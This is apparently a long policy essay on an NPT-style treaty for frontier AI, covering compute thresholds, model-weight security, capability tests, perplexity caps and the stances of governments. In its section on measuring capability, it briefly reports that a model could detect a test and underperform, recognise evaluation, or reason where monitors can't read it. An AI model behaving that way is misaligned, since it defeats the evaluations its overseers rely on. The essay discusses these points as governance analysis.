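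Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, expects the change to bring in more of Anthropic's models than its competitors', because he thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently. If progress is sixfold a year, though, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets only about 15 months of it.

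The disclosure worried people who had hoped to rely on counting chips. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called it really bad news for most of the proposed agreements. Vladimir Nesov replied in the same thread that Anthropic had said only "most" models, so the strongest ones may have used more compute. He guessed that Fable 5 took about 3×10^26 operations and that newer methods could cut this to about 10^26, so the most dangerous capabilities might still need a large, visible cluster. These are an outsider's guesses, but they are consistent with Anthropic's wording.

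The final run also uses only part of the computing power a project needs. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers use huge amounts on experiments before they know what to train. A secret project would therefore need far more than the table shows, unless it could read or steal the methods instead of discovering them itself. This is why MIRI's draft restricts research as well as chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could check such a rule. It finds that checking would be somewhat easier because researchers need computing power to test their ideas and few people can advance the frontier. But a ban on sharing ideas would be far harder to check than a warehouse is to inspect for chips, since a good idea can fit in an email, and many scientists would refuse to accept the ban.

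A limit on chips might therefore still work for a few years. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, suggests tracking how much of the work of developing models AI itself does, which would help warn that this time was running out. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a mathematical model to argue that a pause between two rival powers would also have a time limit. In the model, computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly restarts can pass the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the other less time to respond. The deal is sustainable while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. In Gan's calibration, verified safety research on both sides extends this period to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. These figures are rough because nobody has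 data on a real pause, but two to three years is much shorter than the NPT's first term of 25 years.

### Guarding the model itself

A treaty could instead control model weights, the trained parameters that make up a finished model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without repeating the training. Developers would register each model above some threshold, store its weights at approved sites and let inspectors test the security. Transferring or publishing the weights without authorisation would breach the treaty.

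Nuclear-style accounting would not work, however, because a thief can copy a file without removing the original. Inspectors would have to look for the copying.

The size of a model's file makes it slightly harder to steal. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If a data centre's outgoing connection were limited to one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than eleven days to get the file out, and a guard might notice. The same connection could send text to about 5,000 users at once, at 200 characters a second each. A physical limit on outgoing data is therefore quite practical for a model with a few vetted users, such as Mythos 5, but not for a service with hundreds of millions of customers.

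A rival can also copy a model's abilities without obtaining the file, by collecting large numbers of its answers and training another model to imitate them. This is known as distillation, and the copy is usually weaker than the original. Developers can look for customers who ask suspiciously many questions, but a determined company can spread its questions over thousands of accounts.

Open-weight models are a bigger problem, because their developers give the file away and no inspector can recall it. Mistral, a French company, released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October 2026, and Amazon released an open model called Ergo on 1 December. In Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65 per cent of the tasks at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 per cent. The Rundown AI reported these results and said that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro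 was ahead of Ergo on two coding tests.

Researchers can study open models, companies can run them on private data, and no foreign government can switch them off the way Washington did with Fable 5. A sweeping ban would lose these benefits and come too late for the models already out. A narrower rule could still cover future models by forbidding developers to publish any that pass a certain level of danger, but the treaty would then need a way to measure danger.

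### Measuring what models can do

Developers already test their models for dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test for biological weapons in which novices attempt a simulation of the key steps. Some have the model's help and some don't, and testers compare how often each group succeeds. A test for hacking could use a replica of a bank's network. Some developers also state in advance which capabilities they would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards. Under a treaty, developers would declare their test results to an agency, and a developer would be in breach if its model exceeded an agreed level of capability without those safeguards.

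Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that AI capability has no proper scale. One degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the thermometer, whereas one more point on a benchmark may reflect a large gain in capability or almost none. This is a strong objection to statements such as "AI is improving exponentially", but a weaker one to a treaty limit, because inspectors can see whether a model broke into the replica bank without knowing how much more capable it is than the previous model.

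Cheating is a more practical worry. A developer could test its model with little effort, or the model could detect the test and underperform. Better tools may also let users get more out of a model months after it is tested. To find out what a model could do, inspectors would need a version without safeguards and time to train it further on the task.

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a more general yardstick. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for comparing models by perplexity, which measures how badly they predict text they have not seen. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. A model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability p to the token that really comes next. The score is the average of −log p over the whole passage:

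log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n

A perfect predictor would score zero. According to 机器之心, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.761 on the company's own code, and an unreleased model from November scored 0.732. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the newer model's uncertainty at each step is equivalent to a choice between about 2.1 equally likely options.

The number is attractive because it doesn't reach a ceiling as ordinary benchmarks do, and because a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Pachocki expected new "transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68, though he did not know what they would be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him proposing limits that developers would not cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

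They would have to agree quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's score has been falling by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times faster than before. At that rate, the company would reach 0.70 about two and a half months after its November model, and 0.68 about six weeks later.

On 30 November Altman and Brockman backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Pachocki had been a little more specific about enforcement in September. He wanted auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce mandatory standards, according to Mink in *OpenAI’s chief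 scientist calls for an AI slowdown*.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but opposed using perplexity alone as a limit. He objected first that perplexity leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives his comparison of four older OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

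| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, a considerably more capable model. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that among open-weight reasoning models with equally good perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier (the plausible range was 35 to 75 per cent). If the leading closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, which would still be a large effect for a single limit.

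Kaplan's second objection is that developers could cheat and lose almost nothing. They could change the end of the training process so that the model scored worse at prediction but ended up just as capable after reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for low perplexity, so nobody would complain. By contrast, a company could do badly on a broad test of capability only by selling a worse product or lying. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the deliberately silly example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which could be extremely capable yet have infinite perplexity. They think competent auditors with access to the training code would catch anything so blatant, but that what counts as cheating may sometimes be unclear.

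Companies' scores are not directly comparable either. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the average score per token even if the model predicts words no better. An agency could probably fix this by scoring every model on the same secret text and dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could create a shared test fairly easily.

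Finally, Kaplan fears that a cap would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. He offers some evidence that better prediction goes with better behaviour. Anthropic's four latest models, ordered from weakest to strongest before reinforcement learning, scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67 in its automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. However, the strongest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so its score may not reflect how it behaves outside tests. Kaplan accepts that this evidence is preliminary, and that better predictors may do more of their reasoning where monitors can't read it.

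Larsen and colleagues conclude that a cap would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing AI down. They worry mainly that researchers would keep finding better methods during the cap, and that anyone who broke the cap or stole the methods could then leap ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also finds the measure useful but says it misses "at least half the picture". Kaplan would keep the measure as an early warning, alongside tests of finished models, tests of their ability to evade monitoring, and a record of how much AI speeds up AI research. That combination seems sensible, but each extra test or record gives governments something else to disagree about.

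The companies have also proposed something like inspectors. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams, to verify safety practices and report incidents. OpenAI has made a similar commitment, according to 机器之心. These evaluators could see much more than a satellite can, but they would be there at the company's invitation, whereas IAEA inspectors have authority under a treaty. Nobody has yet proposed a convincing way to get such evaluators into a secret government project.

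### Which design would protect a bank?

The attackers that Lagarde warned banks about don't need to train their own AI models. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks using AI tools, according to CyberScoop. The attackers were using cheap open models or buying illicitly resold access to closed ones. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

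Counting chips would do very little about this. At half a byte per parameter, a common level of compression, a trillion-parameter model needs about 500 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight H100s has 640, and a criminal can rent one by the hour. It would fall below even MIRI's threshold of 16 chips. A cap on perplexity would affect future models, not the ones already in use. Better security for weights is worth having because it would keep the strongest closed models away from thieves, but it would not affect models that companies publish deliberately.

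A test before release would help more. Developers would have to measure the hacking ability of any powerful model before publishing its weights. If it exceeded an agreed level, banks and software companies would get access first and have some months to fix the flaws it found. Closed models would need the same test, with checks on who was buying access, since resale is the other route attackers use. The testers would also have to compare each model with what people could already download. Otherwise they might withdraw a model for doing what Kimi K2.7 could already do, which is the mistake Anthropic attributed to the order of 12 June.

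This is close to the openness about dangerous capabilities that Lagarde suggested in Bologna, but it is quite different from the NPT, because it restricts when a company may release a model and leaves countries free to build one. It is also unusually easy to verify, because anyone can download a new open model and test it. A breach would be discovered within days, without cross-border inspections. But attackers would have the model by then too, and some developers would be in countries that had not signed.

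## Who would accept the bargain, and where would it leave Europe?

Governments join a treaty when they expect to do better inside it than outside. A treaty against the spread of frontier AI could easily reduce Europe's access to it. In June the United States kept two models from foreigners for about two and a half weeks, and such a treaty might require it to do so permanently. The Next Web seemed to assume that more governance would bring more access when it wrote that month that Europe's struggle to get access to Mythos "underscores how far the continent is from the governance framework" Lagarde wanted.

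### Drawing the line

The NPT's drafters could easily decide which countries to recognise as nuclear powers, because five had exploded a nuclear device by 1967 and everyone knew which five. A bomb built to a 1967 design would still destroy a city today, whereas a frontier model stays at the frontier for only a few months. If a treaty recognised every country that had a frontier model on a certain date, some of them would soon have only obsolete ones.

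The United States would be a holder under any definition. Stan reports that Lagarde, speaking in Vienna on 14 September, said the United States had produced 59 notable AI models the year before, China 35, and France and the UK one each. A notable model is not necessarily dangerous, however, and some developers are hard to assign to one country. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London and an American owner.

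China is harder to classify, because its best models trail the American ones by some months. If negotiators set the threshold at the level of Mythos, China might count as a non-holder and would certainly refuse to sign. If they lowered it until China qualified as a holder, the French company Mistral might be close to qualifying too. More countries would qualify as training became cheaper, and with each one the agreement would do less to prevent the technology's spread.

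Europe could probably cross most such lines if it tried. It has 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power, which would be about a million of the frontier chips that Epoch AI counts. That is some 30 times as many as a 90-day training run of 10^26 operations needs. The chips are scattered, busy with other work and often controlled by American cloud companies. Even so, Europe's position is closer to that of West Germany in the 1960s, which could have built a nuclear bomb, than to that of a country that never could have.

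West Germany resisted giving up the option of nuclear weapons. Konrad Adenauer, its former chancellor, called the draft NPT "the Morgenthau Plan squared", after a wartime American proposal to strip Germany of its heavy industry. German politicians feared that the treaty would hold back their civilian nuclear companies and that inspectors would steal industrial secrets. West Germany signed the treaty in 1969 but did not ratify it until 1975. AI has far more commercial uses than nuclear technology, so a European government would have more reason to object than Adenauer did.

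### What would the other countries receive?

Countries that renounced nuclear weapons were promised disarmament talks and help with nuclear energy in return. The obvious equivalent for AI is access to the best models. This would be worth more than help with nuclear energy was, because almost every business can use AI, while many countries never wanted a reactor.

Most developing countries would give up very little by renouncing frontier training, which they can't afford. But in June, while the G7 leaders were debating who should get access to American models, China was offering developing countries free AI. A government that can get a capable model for free has little reason to give up its right to frontier training in exchange for access to a slightly better model.

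The value of China's offer depends on its form. If a country receives a model's weights, it keeps them whatever happens to its relations with Beijing, though it still needs chips and electricity to run the model. A free service hosted in a Chinese data centre could disappear as suddenly as Fable 5 did.

The United States made a similar offer with nuclear technology. Under the Atoms for Peace programme, which President Dwight Eisenhower announced in 1953, it supplied research reactors to friendly countries, including Iran. The programme won goodwill but also spread nuclear skills that the United States later spent decades trying to contain.

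Article I of the NPT forbids nuclear-weapon states from transferring their weapons to anyone. An AI version would forbid China from publishing the weights of its most capable models, which are the most attractive thing it offers poorer countries and the main way its companies win users abroad. China would want a large concession in return, most likely an end to American restrictions on advanced chips. Washington would probably be less willing to concede that than anything else, since the restrictions are its main means of staying ahead.

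Governments that could build frontier models but had none when the treaty was signed would be the hardest to satisfy. India is the obvious example. It refused to join the NPT, and in 1998 Jaswant Singh, who became foreign minister later that year, called the system "nuclear apartheid" in *Foreign Affairs*. India would probably say the same about a treaty that reserved the best AI for the United States and China. Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states have the money to compete and might prefer to wait and see whether they could.

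### Treaties and private companies

Unlike nuclear weapons, frontier models belong to companies, which cannot sign a treaty. A government that joined would have to pass a law requiring its developers to declare large training runs, admit inspectors and keep their weights secure. A developer that broke the rules would answer to its own country's regulator, and its government would answer to the other members.

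The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, already works this way. Its members must declare private chemical plants that make or use certain substances, and international inspectors visit those plants. American chemical companies lobbied for the convention, partly because it restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that stay out. AI developers might do the same for an AI agreement if their country had to join before they could sell abroad. The US Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26, but on condition that no samples taken in the United States go to foreign laboratories. AI companies would ask for at least as much protection for their model weights.

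A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the US Senate. A president can avoid the vote by making an executive agreement, but a later president can usually abandon it just as easily.

The order of 12 June showed how quickly Washington can bind a company, but it relied on export law, which does not limit what a company may train at home. To limit domestic training, the federal government has so far relied mostly on promises. On 29 September, President Donald Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), from Reuters, reports that the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Such an auditor could later check compliance with a treaty, but only if a law gave it access that the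 company could not withdraw.

China has more direct means of control. Since 2023 it has required companies to file details of generative AI services with the internet regulator before offering them to the public. Both governments could therefore make their developers obey a treaty, though they may not want one.

### What Washington has said

Trump became less dismissive of AI's dangers during the autumn, but no keener on regulation. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). LaPresse's *AI, l'Onu avverte* (2026) quotes him as alleging a "conspiracy" against AI. The same article covers a letter from Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, who told governments and developers that the race for more powerful AI was a leap towards greater existential risks.

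Three weeks later Trump announced a task force on AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November Trump said, "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

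His stated worry is China. A rule that bound only American companies would not address that worry, but one that bound Chinese companies equally might. Similarly, the superpowers accepted limits on their missiles because the limits bound both sides. But Washington would need inspections or some other intrusive check to know that China was complying, and the United States would have to accept the same at home. That is hard to reconcile with opposing "any form of robust regulation".

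His administration had already rejected Lagarde's idea, in almost the same words she later used. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control and global governance of AI.

The United States does not object to non-proliferation itself. It restricts chip exports to China, and in June it decided which foreigners could use Anthropic's best models. It can do both without a treaty or any promise to the countries it excludes. But it can't stop Chinese companies from publishing capable models by itself, so help with that is the main thing a treaty could offer Washington.

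### What Beijing has said

Beijing dismissed the call to slow AI down as "alarmism", according to LaPresse. China's position has been fairly consistent since October 2023, when President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. China said in the initiative that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or political system, and it opposed exclusive groups and technological monopolies that hold other countries back. A treaty that permanently divided countries into holders and non-holders would directly contradict these principles, even if China were a holder.

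China also has a practical reason to refuse, because an agreement that froze AI at today's level would keep it behind. It gave a similar answer when Washington asked it to join talks on nuclear arsenals. Some Chinese officials may sincerely think the dangers are exaggerated, but while China is trying to catch up, they have good reason to say so even if they don't believe it.

China favours international bodies in which it has a strong voice. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with an emphasis on sharing the technology with developing countries. Like Article IV of the NPT, the proposal offers countries help, but unlike Article II, it doesn't require them to give anything up.

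The two governments do have some common ground. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither side had to give up anything it wanted, and Trump was not party to the agreement. Xi's initiative also calls for cooperation to keep terrorists and organised criminals from misusing AI, and Trump's phrase "bad elements" could cover the same people. Both countries also have an interest in protecting their banks from criminals.

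These statements point to an agreement aimed at third parties, in which Washington and Beijing would try to keep certain hacking and biological tools from criminals without limiting their own companies' research. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar shared interest when they joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group. But the agreement would work only if China accepted some restriction on open models, and nothing in its public position suggests that it would.

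### Lagarde from August to October

In the months after Venice, Lagarde mainly argued that Europe should build its own AI. She had raised the theme before, saying in Bratislava in November 2025 that Europe had "already missed the opportunity to be a first mover in AI" (The Irish Times, *EU missing the boat on AI, Lagarde warns*, 2025). American Banker's *Lagarde sees danger that AI could breed inequality in Europe* quotes her saying that Europe could no longer count on "frictionless access" to overseas technology.

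In *Panel remarks about the European economy*, delivered to business leaders in Geneva on 19 August, Lagarde (2026) said that Europe had largely missed the first digital revolution and "cannot afford to repeat that experience" with AI. The EU has about 6 per cent of the world's people and 15 per cent of its researchers, so she thinks the difficulty is turning knowledge into business. Growing companies in the EU and San Francisco raise similar amounts in their first five years, but by the tenth year the EU companies have raised about half as much. About 12 per cent of the EU's growing companies have moved abroad, most notably to the United States.

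She blamed barriers between national markets. She cited a study which found that European firms invest more in AI when they see domestic competitors doing so, but that competitors in other countries have little effect. She wanted the EU to finish integrating its capital markets and praised "EU Inc.", a proposed legal form that would let a company operate under one set of rules across the Union. Vasques and Bertuzzi report in *Overcome market fragmentation or miss the AI train, Lagarde warns the EU* that legislators hoped to agree on the capital markets package by the end of the year, but that governments were still divided over central supervision. Her Geneva text does not mention AI's dangers or any international agreement on AI, but it was a short talk about growth, so the omission is weak evidence that she had changed her mind.

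The figures she gave in Vienna the next month support her diagnosis. If the United States has 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power and Europe has 5 per cent, China can have at most 20 per cent. Europe therefore has at least a quarter as much computing power as China, yet France and the UK produced two notable models to China's 35. The comparison is rough, since companies can rent computers abroad and the figures may cover different dates, but a shortage of chips can't fully explain the gap.

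The title of Lagarde's Vienna speech, the ECB's *A new age of capital* (2026), reflects her emphasis on finance. Austria's president, Alexander Van der Bellen, who spoke alongside her, argued that private investment was crucial because governments were short of money, according to News.at's *Lagarde und Van der Bellen fordern Kapitalmarktunion für KI* (2026). Lagarde put the shortfall in European data centres at up to €600 billion over ten years. That is about €60 billion a year, or a third of one per cent of the EU's annual output. Europe can afford this if savers and companies have a good way to invest the money.

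She also made her sharpest statement about dependence there. Within a few years, she said, AI will be clearing bank payments, dispatching trains and monitoring hospital patients, so losing access would affect every sector at once. Stan quotes her calling this "leverage of a kind no trade partner has ever held over Europe", which another country could use in talks on tariffs or digital taxes. Russia's hold over Europe's gas supply was arguably comparable. Europe lost most of that gas in 2022 and coped at great expense, partly by buying from other suppliers. With frontier AI, the other suppliers might also be American, or Chinese. The Bulgarian site Mediapool reports that she worried about either country cutting Europe off.

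By 1 October, Lagarde was treating access to frontier models as a security issue. She said that keeping it would become "a fundamental matter of national security" in her opening speech to a European Systemic Risk Board conference, published by the ECB as *Where AI risks meet* (2026). The quotation comes from a report by the Spanish news agency EFE, carried by ABC Color as *El acceso a los modelos de vanguardia de IA es seguridad nacional* (2026). *EZB/Lagarde* (Bentzien, 2026) adds that she considered the American limits on European companies' access a problem.

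Lagarde again gave a financial reason, saying that losing access to AI models could seriously harm financial stability if nearly every institution relied on a few of them to adjust its trading or find flaws in its systems, according to Lenta.ru, a Russian site citing Bloomberg. Lecourrier.vn's *IA : Lagarde appelle l'Europe à développer ses propres capacités technologiques* (2026) quotes her warning against dependence on a "switch controlled elsewhere". The Chinese business site TMTPost gives a fuller account, in which she wanted Europe to develop its own AI and also become an indispensable part of the AI supply chain.

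Anadolu Ajansı's *ECB Başkanı Christine Lagarde'dan yapay zeka uyarısı* reports that Lagarde also called for global cooperation in the same speech. She quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on the race between the growing power of technology and the wisdom with which people use it. So she wanted both international rules and European self-reliance.

A country can want a technology for itself and oppose its spread, as Britain and France do with nuclear weapons. But Lagarde's argument applies equally to countries outside Europe. If access to frontier models is a matter of national security for Europe, it is one for India and Brazil too, and their banks would suffer just as much if someone abroad cut them off. A European government that used the argument to secure its own access could not easily tell others to accept less.

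### Could Europe have guaranteed access?

One possibility is an AI version of Article IV, in which Europe would agree not to train models above some level and the holders would promise to keep supplying theirs. AI suits this arrangement better than nuclear energy does in one respect. A customer can use a model through the internet without having the weights, whereas a country with its own enrichment plant can turn it towards making bombs.

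That also leaves the supplier able to cut off access. A treaty could require long notice before a cut-off and let an independent panel hear objections. Ninety days' notice, instead of the reported ninety minutes, would give banks time to move to another model. But this protection would still depend on a much stronger party keeping its promise. In 1978 the United States interrupted nuclear fuel exports to the European Community to make it discuss stricter terms, even though the Community had an agreement with the United States and most of its members belonged to the NPT.

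To insure its members against political cut-offs, the IAEA has since 2019 kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, about enough to fill one large reactor. A member in good standing can buy it if its normal supply fails for reasons other than price or technical trouble. An AI equivalent would be a sealed copy of a model in a European data centre, which a neutral operator could switch on if the supplier withdrew its service. Unlike uranium, which keeps for decades, the copy would need replacing every few months, and the supplier could stop sending new ones. American companies would also worry about theft. Still, a bank would be much better off with an old working model than with none, so the idea seems worth pursuing for a few essential uses.

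### Could Europe be a recognised holder?

Alternatively, Europe could have its own frontier AI, and the treaty could allow it. West Germany and the Netherlands did something similar with uranium enrichment. In 1970 they agreed with Britain to build centrifuge plants together, partly so that European reactors would not depend on American fuel. Both gave up nuclear weapons under the NPT and ran their plants under inspection. Their joint company, Urenco, now operates a large enrichment plant in New Mexico, so the Americans depend on it as well. Urenco is the best precedent for Lagarde's hope that Europe can become indispensable.

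Urenco also shows the risk of sharing sensitive technology. Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for one of its Dutch subcontractors in the 1970s and took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, from where his network sold the technology on. An AI model can likewise leak from anyone who holds it, so each additional holder adds to the risk.

The EU is not a state, so it is unclear who would hold the status. The NPT's negotiators faced the same problem, and the United States took the position that a future federal European state could inherit British or French nuclear status but a looser union could not. If France alone were the AI holder because of Mistral, German and Italian banks would depend on Paris instead of Washington. They might well prefer that, since EU law gives them some protection against discrimination by a fellow member. But a holder's first duty under a non-proliferation treaty would be to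 stop publishing the weights of the most capable models. Mistral, Europe's leading candidate, publishes the weights of major models, so it would have to change its business to qualify.

Europe also could not join the bargain by building its own AI without American goodwill, because it mostly uses American chips. It has some leverage through ASML's chip-printing machines. But stopping exports would take effect slowly, since chip factories could keep running the machines they have for some time, whereas a model provider can cut Europe off overnight. Washington could also retaliate, because ASML relies on American components, including light sources made in San Diego. The threat to stop exports is therefore a weaker deterrent than ASML's monopoly suggests, though it would carry weight in a long negotiation.

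### Could the treaty limit only dangerous uses?

A treaty that didn't divide countries into holders and non-holders would avoid the problem of Europe's status. The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same rules to every member. It bans the use of toxic chemicals as weapons but allows them for industry, medicine and other peaceful purposes. An AI agreement could likewise ban the use of AI for attacks on banks or for help with biological weapons, while leaving every country free to train models.

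A ban on uses does little by itself to stop criminals, who are already breaking the law. In November Lagarde described the attackers as anonymous and hard to trace, according to EconoTimes, so threatening to punish them would deter few of them. The rules would have to apply earlier, to the companies that release the models or sell access to them.

Attackers and banks look for the same flaws, so a developer can't remove the attackers' use of a model and keep the banks'. It has to decide which customers to trust. If Washington alone chose those customers, European banks would be in the same position as in June. An agreement on uses would therefore need a clause giving banks, central banks and security agencies in every member country access to restricted models on the same terms as their American counterparts.

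This is the most promising option because it requires the least from everyone. The United States would keep its lead, though it would have to give up some freedom to favour its own companies. China would have to give up some freedom to publish model weights, but could say that it had not accepted an inferior status. Europe could keep building models. The arrangement would not end Europe's dependence in the many other parts of the economy that Lagarde listed in Vienna, so her case for European models would stand whether or not anyone signed.

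## How did observers and governments respond?

Almost nobody responded directly to Lagarde's nuclear comparison. Some news outlets repeated it and others left it out, but searches in English, Italian, French and Spanish found no reply from a government, an AI company or an arms-control specialist. The lack of replies doesn't show whether they agreed with her, because she had proposed no plan for them to accept or reject, the ECB has no authority over AI developers, and the G7 leaders were discussing AI themselves that day.

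In the autumn, many more people compared AI with nuclear weapons, and governments took several steps to address AI's risks. Most of this probably had causes other than Lagarde's call in Venice, though it can look like a response to it.

### What the press took from the speech

The comparison made headlines mainly in the technology and cryptocurrency press. The Next Web and Yellow both led with it, and neither quoted anyone else's view of it. Yellow added that the IMF had pointed out that no global cybersecurity authority exists to coordinate a response to AI-assisted attacks on banks. Such a body would address Lagarde's main worry more directly than a non-proliferation treaty, although it could act only once attackers had the tools.

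The Italian news agencies focused on President Mattarella. Bastianello led with his appeal to the EU, as did Italpress' *IA, Mattarella "L'UE deve compiere un salto* (2026). Il Sole 24 Ore's main report on the symposium mentions Lagarde only as one of the guest speakers. The newspaper covered her remarks in separate short items and, in one headline, credited them with dampening optimism on the markets. The remarks quoted there were about share prices and debt, so even if the headline was right, investors were probably not reacting to the idea of a treaty.

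The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, keeps a public database of harm from AI. Its entry *ECB President Warns of AI-Induced Financial Stability Risks* (2026) classifies the speech as an "AI hazard", meaning that harm is plausible but hasn't happened. An AI system wrote the entry, which covers market vulnerabilities and dependence on a few technology companies but leaves out nuclear treaties.

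The clearest result of the speech came from the ECB, which did not need another country's consent to act. Lagarde had promised in Venice to write to bank chief executives, and in July the ECB's top supervisor, Claudia Buch, sent them a letter. According to The Edge Singapore, Buch asked for action plans by the end of October. Banks were to install software patches faster, use AI in their own defences and watch their outside suppliers more closely. In the longer term, they were to replace ageing systems.

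### The comparison spreads in September

Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons multiplied in the second half of September, probably because of warnings from the AI companies. JB Pritzker, the Democratic governor of Illinois, wrote that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with Elon Musk, had all issued warnings within a few weeks. He called them "competitors who agree on almost nothing". World leaders were also about to gather at the United Nations in New York, and AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reported one such comparison on 16 September.

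The idea appealed to people on both sides of American politics. Maness (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology*, a column for the conservative site Townhall, wanted to apply the lessons of nuclear policy to AI and keep humans accountable for it. Pritzker called AI "dangerous on the level of nuclear weapons" in a television interview on 20 September, reported in ABC News' *Gov. Pritzker* (2026). But he rejected Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence, arguing that AI already exists and a ban would not work, which was much the same premise Lagarde had started from in Venice.

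Ten days later, Pritzker (2026) opened *March Us Toward the Summit, Not the Chasm* with President Lyndon Johnson signing the NPT at the White House in 1968. He credited dialogue, negotiation and a shared fear of destruction with bringing the superpowers back from the brink. This confuses non-proliferation with arms control. The NPT restrained countries that had no bomb but did not cap the superpowers' arsenals, and the Soviet arsenal kept growing until 1986. The Next Web's account of Lagarde's speech contains the same confusion.

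Pritzker asked for much less than a treaty on who may hold AI. He wanted a federal law that built on the one he had signed in Illinois in July, which requires AI companies to publish their risks and safeguards, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and submit to an independent audit every year. The audits begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. In the television interview he had stressed work with allies, but by 30 September he also wanted immediate talks with adversaries. He complained that Trump had just missed a chance to start them when Xi Jinping visited the White House.

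In France, Pascal Lamy, who ran the World Trade Organization from 2005 to 2013 and was previously the EU's trade commissioner, made the nuclear comparison in a podcast at the end of October. LCP's *L’intelligence artificielle, c’est un peu comme la bombe nucléaire* reports his view that someone will have to verify that AI's risks are contained, which requires international agreements. But he also said that the United States and China have no real reason to cooperate on AI because they are rivals.

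Lamy therefore wanted to work from the bottom up, starting with cybersecurity specialists, who would meet, agree on what counts as a serious incident, and set up a platform for sharing incident reports. Companies, campaign groups and scientific institutions would take part alongside governments. This could start without a summit, and banks would learn sooner about new kinds of attack. But it would not stop a rival from building anything, and companies might not report embarrassing incidents unless the law required it.

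There is no indication that Pritzker or Lamy took the comparison from Lagarde. Bill Gates had already likened AI to nuclear technology in 2019. Lagarde, Pritzker and Lamy all invoked nuclear weapons, but they asked mainly for openness and a way to handle accidents.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, asked for considerably more, telling the UN Security Council in September that governments should license frontier AI as they license medicines, aircraft and nuclear power. He also said that no company or state should develop a system that could cause large-scale harm. Unlike the NPT, which allows a few states to have nuclear weapons, that rule would make no exceptions.

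### Is non-proliferation the right lesson?

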